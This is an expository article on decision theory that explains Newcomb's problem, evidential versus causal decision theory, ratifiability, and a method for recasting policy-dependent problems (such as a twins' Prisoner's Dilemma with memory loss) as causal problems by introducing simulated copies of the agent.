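# Recasting decision problems in which others respond to one's policy as causal decision problems

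## Why a policy can matter beyond the acts it produces

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. In most textbook problems, the circumstances the agent faces do not depend on how it decides. Whether it rains, for example, does not depend on a commuter's rule for carrying an umbrella. In some problems, though, another agent predicts the decision maker, runs a copy of it, or thinks so much like it that the two tend to choose alike. What the other agent does then depends on the decision maker's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the decision maker can distinguish. A commuter's policy might be to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast and to toss a coin when the forecast is doubtful. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about how to choose when others respond to one's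 policy. One approach is to rewrite the problem so that the dependence on the policy becomes ordinary cause and effect, and then apply causal reasoning.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, named after the physicist who devised it, William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this, and nobody can now change what is in the boxes. (In Nozick's own version both boxes are opaque, according to *What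 Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008); the transparent box is a later convenience and leaves the structure as it was.)

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of choice give opposite advice here. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, an EDT agent picks the act *a* that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility conditional on doing *a*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing anything that the act does not cause.

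The two quantities usually rank acts in the same order. Studying for an exam, for example, makes passing more likely and is also good news about passing. The rankings can differ when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. Sjölander's running example is the smoking lesion, a genetic condition that inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. In many versions, smoking itself is harmless. Smokers still get cancer more often than non-smokers, so smoking is bad news, and an agent who applies EDT in a simple way would not smoke. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking would smoke, because giving it up would not remove the lesion.

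In Newcomb's problem, the EDT calculation depends on the predictor's accuracy, R, the probability that the forecast matches the choice. Conditional on one-boxing, the agent expects R × $1,000,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it expects $1,000 plus (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts the break-even point at R = 0.5005, so EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The predictor's accuracy does not affect a CDT agent's choice, because the box is already full or already empty, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.

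Nozick thought that opinions would divide only over a nearly perfect predictor, and that at an accuracy of 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and points out that many later authors have argued over predictors that are about 90% accurate, and that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He thinks taking both boxes is right whenever the predictor relies on statistical patterns, such as how people of a certain background usually choose.

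The same difficulty can arise without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who are isolated from each other. Each twin does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Because the twins know they think alike, one twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other is cooperating too, although it has no effect on what the other does. Each twin faces the same problem as the agent in front of the boxes, with the other twin's cooperation in place of the million.

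### Choosing the rule in advance

One can also ask which policy the agent would have wanted before the problem began. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected utility when the agent compares policies at that point and counts every response to them. Suppose a teacher is deciding before term whether to accept late essays. Once an essay is late, accepting it does little harm and helps the student. But students plan around the teacher's policy, so the teacher has to consider how many essays will be late under each option. The ex ante optimal policy may well be to refuse late essays, even if accepting a particular one, considered alone, would be better.

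With a reliable predictor, a policy of always one-boxing is worth about $1,000,000 and a policy of always two-boxing about $1,000, so one-boxing is the ex ante optimal policy. Many causal theorists accept that comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their position, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, but two-boxing is still the rational act once it does. On this account, Newcomb's problem is an odd situation that rewards irrationality. The position is consistent, but it implies that an agent can justify a policy beforehand and then be unable to justify carrying it out.

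The meaning of "before" matters here. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, then a commitment made at age thirty has no causal influence on the forecast, and a causal reasoner choosing a policy at thirty would still choose to two-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, avoid this difficulty by defining a policy's expected utility as the utility the agent should expect given that it has that policy, however others' behaviour comes to depend on it. In that sense, the ex ante standard is evidential. It remains an open question whether a causal reasoner deciding on the spot can meet it.

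In these problems, others respond to the agent's policy, and the act alone may not determine their response. Neal recalls Nozick's proviso that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random. Under this proviso, two agents might each take only the opaque box and get different results. One was always going to one-box and finds a million dollars, while the other one-boxed on the toss of a fair coin and finds nothing. A table that lists only acts and states of the boxes omits the difference between their policies, and a rewritten problem has to include it.

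### The agent may be the copy

Suppose the predictor builds a detailed copy of the agent, puts it in front of a replica of the two boxes, and watches what it does. If the copy is good enough, it has the same thoughts as the original and cannot tell that it is a copy. An agent deciding in front of the boxes should therefore accept that it might be either one. Aaronson (2013) suggested in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that any reliable predictor would have to contain such a copy, and Neal holds that a nearly perfect predictor would have to.

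The agent now needs *self-locating beliefs*, which are probabilities about which of several indistinguishable decision points it currently occupies. These beliefs arise naturally in problems with *imperfect recall*, where the agent cannot tell some decision points apart or forgets having passed them. For example, someone deciding whether to take a daily tablet may not remember whether they have already taken it. Similarly, an original and its copy can be treated for formal purposes as one agent who decides twice and cannot tell the first occasion from the second.

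Once the agent takes the possibility seriously, CDT no longer favours two-boxing. If the agent is the copy, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If the agent is the original, the contents are fixed and one-boxing loses $1,000. Cooper and colleagues give each possibility a probability of one half:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

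With even odds of being the copy, one-boxing is better by $499,500 in expectation, and every term in the sum is a causal effect. More generally, if q is the agent's probability of being the copy, one-boxing is better whenever q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000, which is true when q is more than 1 in 1,001.

Neal arrives at the same $499,500. This is half of what one might expect, because an agent who always one-boxes ends up $999,000 richer than one who always two-boxes. Neal explains that the causal sum gives the value of only one decision, made by someone who may be either the original or the copy and who holds the other's decision fixed. There are two such decisions, which together are worth $999,000.

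The argument assumes that the copy wants the original to have the money, and Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it didn't. The case is harder when the predictor runs no copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because anything certain to act exactly as the agent does has a claim to count as the agent. Neal does not extend the identification to such cases, and he still favors taking both boxes when the predictor relies only on statistics. The problem can be rewritten mathematically on either view, but the two views differ on whether the rewritten problem describes the agent's actual situation or is only a useful model of it.

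### What a recasting has to deliver

Rewriting Newcomb's problem to include a copy of the agent is an example of a *recasting*. A recasting succeeds if choices in the new problem matter only through what they cause, every policy has the same expected utility as in the original, and a causal reasoner in the new problem can endorse the best policy.

The copy meets the demand about causes by splitting one choice into two. In the original problem, a single decision both takes the boxes and is reflected in an earlier forecast. In the recast problem, the copy's act determines what the boxes contain and the original agent's act determines which boxes are taken, so neither act has to affect the past. The approach also differs from theories on which the agent chooses something more abstract than an act, such as the output of its own reasoning, and thereby influences both the forecast and the physical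 choice. An agent who may be a copy influences only one of them.

Preserving expected utility for *every* policy is more demanding than it may look, because policies include random ones. Let p be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. If the predictor runs one copy and acts on what the copy does, it fills the opaque box with probability p, and the policy is worth

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000 + p × $999,000

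This recasting is faithful if the predictor fills the box with probability p for an agent who one-boxes with probability p. It is not faithful if the predictor is perfect and follows Nozick's proviso, leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. The two problems agree on the policies people usually discuss, with always one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and always two-boxing worth $1,000, so checking only those two would not reveal the error. But an agent who tosses a fair coin would expect only $500 in the original and $500,500 in the version with a copy.

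Imperfect prediction is easier to accommodate. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who fills the box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. They recast the predictor's unreliability as an ordinary chance event by having the predictor toss a fair coin. On heads, it fills the box with probability 0.5. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes therefore finds the million with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and one that always two-boxes finds it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The agent should now put its probability of being the copy at 1/4 or 1/3, depending on a disputed rule for self-locating beliefs. Both figures are far above the 1 in 1,001 needed to favor one-boxing, so a causal reasoner takes one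 box.

We can say that a causal reasoner endorses a policy if the policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that the agent sees no reason to deviate from it at any single decision point, given that it expects to follow it at all the others. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the idea to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it to deal with cases like Newcomb's. Suppose someone can put aside $50 a month towards a $600 holiday. If she expects to save in the other eleven months, saving this month is worthwhile because she needs the last $50 for the holiday, so saving every month is ratifiable. Never saving is also ratifiable, because if she expects to save nothing in the other months, $50 won't buy the holiday and she may as well spend it on dinner. The best policy ought to be ratifiable, but a bad policy sometimes is too. This doesn't happen in the version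 of Newcomb's problem with one copy, where the $499,500 advantage of one-boxing is the same whatever the agent expects to do at the other decision point, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

Recasting is useful in practice because much is already known about the problems it produces. Cooper and colleagues draw on a theorem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 for decisions with imperfect recall. If all the dependence on the agent's policy runs through exact copies, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner, provided that the agent assigns its self-locating beliefs by a suitable rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer later turned this into a way to solve such problems. They showed that, under the same rule, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift of probability towards any action would raise its ex ante expected utility. Candidate policies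 can therefore be found by writing expected utility as a function of the policy and examining its slope. For the single-copy predictor, that function is $1,000 + p × $999,000, where p is the probability of one-boxing. It rises all the way to p = 1, so the only ratifiable policy is to one-box with certainty.

Anyone who can write down the function can find the best policy by maximizing it directly, without the copies. But Cooper and colleagues say they also want beliefs that give a causal reasoner, deciding in the moment, good reason to do what the policy requires, and the copies are meant to supply that reason. They may also help to keep it from spreading to cases where it does not belong. As long as the agent believes in copies only where someone might plausibly run them, it can one-box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the lesion case, since nobody decides who has the lesion by consulting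 a copy of the smoker.

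## Writing the problem down: states, dependants and dependence functions

Recasting a problem requires first describing it in a way that includes every response to the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues use a description general enough to cover Newcomb's problem, the psychological twins and many less familiar cases. They treat a decision problem as a process that moves from one state to the next. In each state some part of the world acts, and the action helps to determine the next state. Eventually the process ends and the agent receives a payoff.

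The parts of the world that act are the *dependants*. A dependant may be another agent, a prediction or the decision maker's own body, and its behaviour depends on the decision maker's policy. The *dependence function*, F, takes that policy as input and returns a policy for each dependant.

### The components and the order of events

The full definition has nine components. The table below illustrates them with the unreliable predictor from earlier, who is right 75% of the time. As before, p is the probability that the agent one-boxes.

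| Component | Meaning | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states | The prediction, the choice with a full box, the choice with an empty box, and four endings |
| S_T | The terminal states, where the process stops | The four endings: $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 |
| P₀ | The initial distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each non-terminal state | The process always starts at the prediction |
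| n | The number of dependants | Two: the agent in front of the boxes (1) and the predictor (2) |
| i | The index function, which assigns a dependant to each non-terminal state | The predictor acts at the prediction, the agent at both choices |
| A | The finite set of actions | One-box or two-box; for the predictor, these mean "fill the box" and "leave it empty" |
| T | The transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action | Filling the box leads to the choice with a full box, and so on |
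| u | The agent's utility at each terminal state | The dollar amount |
| F | The dependence function | F₁(p) = p and F₂(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p |

Dependant 1 represents the agent, which has no entry of its own. Its dependence function is the identity, so it always has the same policy as the agent and is in effect a copy of the agent.

Events then run in this order:

1. The agent adopts a policy, π₀.
2. Each dependant j adopts the policy Fⱼ(π₀).
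3. Chance selects a starting state according to P₀.
4. The dependant assigned to that state draws an action from its policy.
5. Chance selects the next state according to T.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, with fresh and independent draws each time, until the process reaches a terminal state.
7. The agent receives the utility of that terminal state.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so a state has to include any information that matters later. This is why the two choices in the table are separate states, even though the agent cannot tell them apart. Cooper and colleagues also assume that the process ends with probability 1, wherever it starts and whatever the dependants' policies. This keeps the expected number of decision points finite, which matters when the agent has to assign probabilities to being at each of them.

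Suppose dependant j acts in state s. The probability of moving from s to s′ is a sum over the actions that j might take:

M(s → s′) = Σₐ Fⱼ(a | π₀) × T(s′ | s, a)

Here Fⱼ(a | π₀) is the probability that j takes action a when the agent's policy is π₀. A *history* is a complete run of states s₀, s₁, …, sₜ ending in a terminal state. Its probability is the product of the steps:

P(s₀ … sₜ | π₀) = P₀(s₀) × M(s₀ → s₁) × … × M(sₜ₋₁ → sₜ)

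The ex ante expected utility of the policy is the average utility over all histories, weighted by these probabilities:

E(u | π₀) = Σ u(sₜ) × P(s₀ … sₜ | π₀)

For the unreliable predictor, the formula gives

F₂(p) × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $251,000 + p × $499,000

which matches the earlier figures at p = 1 and p = 0. Nozick's proviso about random choosers requires a change to F₂ only. For a perfect predictor who follows it, F₂(p) is 1 when p = 1 and 0 for every smaller p. The states, transitions and payoffs stay the same.

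If every dependence function is the identity, all the dependants are copies and the problem becomes a single-player game of imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study problems of this kind, including the Absentminded Driver, in which a driver cannot tell one motorway exit from another. Cooper and colleagues add dependants that respond to the agent without copying it. (Reinforcement learning has a close relative, the Newcomblike decision process, in which transitions and rewards may depend directly on the policy.)

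### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a complication. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora, who reason very similarly, have robbed a bank, and the police have caught them. Each can cooperate (C) by refusing to testify against the other, or defect (D) by testifying. Theodora first takes a powerful sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories. The police then wake her twice, and she makes the choice each time. If she defects on either occasion, she incriminates Dorothea. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Both twins know all of this, and each cares only about her own sentence. The payoffs, with Dorothea's first, are:

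| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Dorothea defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dorothea is the agent, so only her payoffs enter the utility function. The formal version has five non-terminal states and places Theodora's choices before Dorothea's. Every transition is certain once the action is known, so all the randomness comes from the twins' policies.

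| State | Who acts | Next state after C | Next state after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Th₀: first awakening | Theodora | Th-C | Th-D |
| Th-C: second awakening, after cooperating | Theodora | Do-C | Do-D |
| Th-D: second awakening, after defecting | Theodora | Do-D | Do-D |
| Do-C: Theodora has cooperated twice | Dorothea | Ends with 3 | Ends with 5 |
| Do-D: Theodora has defected at least once | Dorothea | Ends with 0 | Ends with 2 |

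Theodora's action in Th-D makes no difference to the outcome. The state stays in the model because the police wake her anyway, and it will count as a decision point when Dorothea asks how many there are.

Let p be the probability that Dorothea cooperates, and F(p) the probability that Theodora cooperates on any one awakening. In the first version of the example, Dorothea believes that

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

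This function describes a twin who is like Dorothea but more indecisive. At p = 1/2 it gives 1/2. If Dorothea is certain to defect, Theodora still cooperates with probability 1/6, and if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so with probability only 5/6. The function's slope is 4p(1 − p), so Theodora's probability changes one for one with Dorothea's near p = 1/2 and barely changes near p = 0 and p = 1.

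To find Dorothea's expected utility, let Q be the probability that Theodora cooperates on both awakenings. Cooperating is then worth 3Q to Dorothea, and defecting is worth 5Q + 2(1 − Q), or 2 + 3Q. Whatever Q is, defecting brings her 2 more. Since she cooperates with probability p, her expected utility is

p × 3Q + (1 − p) × (2 + 3Q) = 2(1 − p) + 3Q

Theodora's two actions are independent draws from the same policy, so Q = F(p)², and

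E(u | p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

| p | F(p) | F(p)² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.132 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.75 |
| 0.88 | 0.807 | 0.651 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 2.08 |

Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth 25/12. The ex ante optimal policy is to cooperate with probability p ≈ 0.88. Near p = 1, Theodora hardly responds to small changes in Dorothea's policy, so Dorothea can defect occasionally and lose little of her twin's cooperation. The worst policy is to cooperate with probability p ≈ 0.36, because Dorothea then gives up much of the gain from defecting and gets little cooperation in return.

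In the second version, Dorothea also takes a drug. With probability 0.2 it confuses her and she chooses at random; otherwise it leaves her reasoning alone. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she will actually do so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea believes that Theodora will cooperate on both awakenings with this same overall probability. Two independent awakenings produce that result if Theodora cooperates on each one with probability

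F(p) = √(0.1 + 0.8p)

Even Dorothea is no longer an exact copy of the agent here. The agent's policy is what she would do with a clear head, and the woman in the cell is a dependant who follows it imperfectly, with a dependence function of 0.8p + 0.1. The square root disappears from the utility, because Theodora has to cooperate twice:

2 × (1 − (0.8p + 0.1)) + 3 × (0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p

The best policy is therefore to cooperate with certainty, for an expected utility of 2.9.

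### Choices in setting up the model

A part of the world counts as a dependant if the agent believes that the part's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. The dependence may arise from prediction or similarity, but the function F records only how a dependant responds, not why. Anything that does not respond, such as the weather, can go into the initial distribution or the transition function. A dependant follows one policy in every state assigned to it, which fits Theodora's case because she cannot tell her awakenings apart. If she kept her memory and might behave differently the second time, her second awakening could be a separate dependant with its own dependence function.

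The basic setting also leaves out what the agent observes, although people normally work out where they are from what they see. Suppose Dorothea wears red shoes and Theodora wears blue ones. If Dorothea gives probability only to decision points at which someone sees red shoes, she rules out being in Theodora's position, even though Theodora's choice still depends on hers. Cooper and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can prevent CDT from endorsing the ex ante optimal policy. A predictor might also run several copies of the agent in a single state and show each one something different, so that the state has no single observation.

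If a problem needs observations, the agent's policy gives a separate distribution over actions for each one, and F takes the whole collection as its input. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one with probability x, where x is the probability that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The agent's policy is a pair (x, y), where y is the probability that it would one-box on seeing the larger box empty, and the predictor's dependence function is F(x, y) = x. What the agent would do on seeing a full box therefore affects events that occur before it sees anything. Cooper and colleagues extend their results to such problems by taking one observation at a time and holding the policy for the others fixed, which leaves a problem with a single observation.

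The definition gives everyone the same set of actions, but only for convenience. If a dependant has fewer actions than the agent, the modeller can add duplicates of existing ones. If it has more, the modeller can split its choice into stages. Suppose the predictor can put $1,000,000, $500,000 or nothing in the opaque box, while the agent still has two actions. One dependant decides whether the box gets $1,000,000, and if it does not, another decides whether it gets $500,000 or nothing. The dependence functions for the two stages must together reproduce the original probabilities of the three amounts.

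The assumption of independent draws is more substantive. It means that, given the policies, Theodora's action on her first awakening carries no information about her action on the second. If she instead did the same thing both times, say because she decided with one coin toss before falling asleep, she would cooperate overall with probability F(p) rather than F(p)². In the first version of the example, Dorothea's best policy would then be to cooperate with probability of about 0.79, which would be worth about 2.69. So F alone does not determine the value of a policy, and the description must also specify how the draws are related. Cooper and colleagues show that their results do not hold if the assumption is dropped altogether.

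### Two ways to judge a policy in advance

The formula for E(u | π₀) conditions on the agent's policy, which makes the standard evidential. A causal theorist might prefer to pick a time before the problem begins, suppose that an outside intervention sets the agent's policy at that time, and count only what the intervention causes.

The two standards agree if the chosen time is early enough for all the dependence to be causal. They can disagree if the predictor relies on the agent's genes. Suppose such a predictor is perfect, and let g be the probability, in the agent's view at the age of thirty, that its genes led the predictor to fill the opaque box. Leaving aside the possibility that the agent is itself a copy, the values are:

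| Standard | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: condition on the policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Causal: intervene at age thirty | g × $1,000,000 | g × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Causal: intervene on the genes before birth | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A causal theorist would commit to two-boxing at age thirty. If the same theorist imagined choosing their own genes before birth, they would choose ones that lead to one-boxing. The causal standard thus gives different answers at different times, and applying it requires knowing how the dependence arises. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave the mechanism open, so they use the evidential standard throughout.

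Because the definition leaves the mechanism open, much depends on what the modeller judges to be a dependant. The smoking lesion, like the gene-based predictor, involves a common cause of the choice and the outcome. Suppose smoking gives the agent a utility of 1 and the lesion causes a cancer that brings a loss of 10. If the lesion belongs to the initial distribution with a fixed probability of 0.5, an agent who smokes with probability p expects p − 5 and does best to smoke. If the lesion is a dependant with F(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the agent expects p − 10 × (0.2 + 0.6p), or −2 − 5p, and does best to abstain. The formal definition allows both models. To choose between them, the modeller must decide whether the agent's policy is evidence about the lesion, and even if it is, a causal theorist may doubt that this evidence should count.

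Philosophers also dispute whether any ex ante standard bears on what an agent should do later. Wolfgang Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing beforehand should do so. By commitment he means what others call *binding*, which makes one's future self carry out the plan without making a decision. The ex ante standard, however, compares policies whether or not the agent can bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. On that view, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not count against CDT. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

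## Expanding a state into a tree of simulated copies

When Dorothea's problem is described with a dependence function, Theodora's probability of cooperating still depends on Dorothea's policy, but none of Dorothea's acts causes it to change. Cooper and colleagues replace each of Theodora's decisions with several decisions by copies of Dorothea, whose choices cause Theodora to cooperate or defect. The method works for any dependant who could be acting on a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's behaviour. The dependence functions of the unreliable predictor and of Theodora in the first version of her example have this form, but some others do not.

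For a dependant with dependence function F, the procedure is as follows.

1. Find a number N and a rule g that takes a list of N actions and returns a probability for each action the dependant might take. If A₁, …, A_N are independent draws from the agent's policy π₀, the average output of the rule must equal the dependant's policy: F(π₀) = E[g(A₁, …, A_N)], for every π₀.
2. Replace each state s in which the dependant acts with a tree of states (s, a₁…a_k). Here a₁…a_k is a record of the k sample actions so far, and k runs from 0 to N − 1.
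3. Let a copy of the agent act in each of these states. The first N − 1 copies only extend the record.
4. When the Nth copy has acted, apply g to the full list, draw the dependant's action from the result, and move to the next state as the original problem would. The next tree starts with an empty record.
5. Keep the payoffs and the starting probabilities, and treat every decision point as a copy of the agent, so that all the dependence functions are now the identity.

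A dependant who already copies the agent exactly needs only N = 1 and a rule that returns the sampled action. The states in which Dorothea herself acts therefore do not change.

### The predictor who is right 75% of the time

In the earlier recasting of this predictor, a fair coin decided between randomly choosing whether to fill the box and simulating one copy of the agent. The formal description includes the coin in the initial distribution. With probability 1/4 the process starts at the agent's choice with a full box, with probability 1/4 it starts at the agent's choice with an empty box, and with probability 1/2 it starts at a state where a copy acts. If the copy one-boxes, the process moves to the agent's choice with a full box. Otherwise, it moves to the agent's choice with an empty box.

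The five steps above lead to a slightly different model. Take N = 1, and let g fill the box with probability 3/4 if the copy one-boxes and 1/4 if it two-boxes. The average output is

(3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

which is the predictor's dependence function. With only one copy there is nothing to record, so the tree has a single state and only the transition out of it changes. One can think of this as the same fair coin, tossed after the copy has acted: on heads the predictor ignores the copy and fills the box at random.

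| | Coin before copy | Copy before coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a copy runs | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of a full box if a copy runs and one-boxes | 1 | 3/4 |
| Chance of a full box if a copy runs and two-boxes | 0 | 1/4 |
| Overall chance of a full box | 0.25 + 0.5p | 0.25 + 0.5p |
| Expected utility | $251,000 + p × $499,000 | $251,000 + p × $499,000 |
| Average number of decision points | 1.5 | 2 |

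### Theodora as a vote among three copies

Theodora's dependence function is F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Its highest power is p³, so it is natural to try three copies. If each copy cooperates with probability p, any particular sequence of three choices has a probability made up of three factors, each either p or 1 − p. To find g, we need to write F entirely in terms of this kind. Since p + (1 − p) equals 1, we can multiply the shorter terms by it as often as necessary:

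1/6 = (1/6) × (p + (1 − p))³

2p² = 2p² × (p + (1 − p))

Expanding these and collecting terms gives

F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

This is the *Bernstein form* of the polynomial. According to *New coins from old, smoothly* (2008), a paper on simulating one biased coin with tosses of another, every polynomial of degree at most n has a Bernstein form of degree n. To get g, we divide each coefficient by the number of orders in which the copies could produce the corresponding result.

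| Copies that cooperate | Possible orders | Coefficient | Theodora's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

So Theodora follows the majority of three copies with probability 5/6 and goes against it with probability 1/6. Following the majority explains why she barely responds to small changes in Dorothea's policy near p = 0 and p = 1. When Dorothea almost always cooperates, a single defecting copy rarely changes the majority.

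The division must produce valid probabilities, and here it does. A negative coefficient would have ruled out a rule with three copies. *Combinatorial Bernoulli Factories* (2020) describes the same restriction for coins. If a procedure uses a limited number of tosses, the probability of each output has no negative coefficients when written in this form.

Theodora's first awakening, Th₀, becomes a tree of seven states. A copy of Dorothea acts in each, and the letters record what the earlier copies did.

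```
Th₀ ──C──> (Th₀, C) ──C──> (Th₀, CC)
 │            └──────D──> (Th₀, CD)
 │
 └───D──> (Th₀, D) ──C──> (Th₀, DC)
              └──────D──> (Th₀, DD)
```

The process passes through three of the seven states, one for each copy. After the third copy acts, the process moves to Th-C or Th-D with the probabilities that g gives.

| Record when the third copy acts | Chance of Th-C if it cooperates | Chance of Th-C if it defects |
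|---|---|---|
| CC | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| CD or DC | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| DD | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The third copy's choice matters only if the first two copies disagreed.

The second awakening needs two more trees of the same shape, one for Th-C and one for Th-D. From the Th-C tree, the process goes to Do-C if Theodora cooperates again and to Do-D if she defects. Three copies also run in the Th-D tree, but the process always goes from there to Do-D because Theodora has already incriminated her sister. The three trees, together with Do-C and Do-D, contain 23 non-terminal states, compared with five before the expansion. Every history contains seven decisions, six by copies inside Theodora's awakenings and one by Dorothea as herself.

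### Why the two problems are equivalent

Cooper and colleagues prove that the construction preserves the dynamics and the expected utility of every policy. They do this by comparing the original and rewritten problems one move at a time.

1. Both problems start in state s with probability P₀(s). In the rewritten problem, the record is empty at that point.
2. Suppose the process has just entered the tree for s. The N copies act independently and all follow π₀, so they produce the list a₁…a_N with probability π₀(a₁) × … × π₀(a_N).
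3. Given that list, the process moves on to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, g(a₁…a_N)). This is the average of T(s′ | s, a) over the dependant's possible actions, weighted by the probabilities that g assigns to them.
4. Averaging over all possible lists gives E[T(s′ | s, g(A₁…A_N))]. Since T(s′ | s, ·) is itself a weighted average, we may average the outputs of g first and apply T afterwards. The result is T(s′ | s, E[g(A₁…A_N)]), or T(s′ | s, F(π₀)), which is the probability M(s → s′) of the same move in the original problem.
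5. Now take any history of the rewritten problem and collapse it, replacing each run of N states from one tree with the single state s. The collapsed history has the right starting probabilities by step 1 and the right probability for each move by step 4. Nothing else carries over from one tree to the next, because the record starts afresh. Collapsed histories therefore have exactly the same distribution as original ones.
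6. Collapsing a history does not alter its terminal state or its payoff. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility in both problems.

For example, suppose p = 1/2 and take the history in which Theodora cooperates twice and Dorothea then cooperates, for a payoff of 3. In the original problem, this history has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. In the rewritten problem, the six copies can choose in 64 different ways. All 64 can produce this history, because Theodora sometimes goes against the majority, and together they give it a probability of 1/8.

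Preserving the dynamics is a stronger requirement than preserving expected utility. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in a single-player game of imperfect recall, the player's expected utility is always a polynomial in the policy, and they show that one can also turn any polynomial into such a game. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) describes a conversion with one branch for each term. Dorothea's expected utility, multiplied out, is

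(16/3)p⁶ − 16p⁵ + 12p⁴ − (4/3)p³ + 2p² − 2p + 25/12

This has seven terms, so chance picks one of seven branches with equal probability. On the branch for −16p⁵, the player makes up to five decisions in a row. If she cooperates every time, she receives 7 × (−16) = −112. If she defects, the branch ends with a payoff of 0. The other branches work the same way, except that the branch for the constant term pays out without any decision. The game gives every policy the correct expected utility, which is enough to calculate the best policy. But it leaves out Theodora, and a payoff of −112 makes no sense in a problem where Dorothea can only get 0, 2, 3 or 5. It is hard to see how Dorothea could use the game to think about where she might be, whereas in the tree of copies she can at least suppose that she is one of the copies whose votes Theodora is about to count.

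### More decision points, different beliefs

The construction adds decision points. On average, the rewritten process visits states in the tree for s N times as often as the original process visits s. Every history in Dorothea's problem had three decision points and now has seven.

The expansion affects the agent's self-locating beliefs. Under *generalised thirding* (GT), the agent's credence in being at a decision point is proportional to the expected number of times that point occurs. Counting the original three decision points equally would give Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself, but GT gives her 1/7 in the rewritten problem. In the two models of the unreliable predictor, the agent's credence in being the copy is 1/3 if the coin toss comes before the copy and 1/2 if it comes after.

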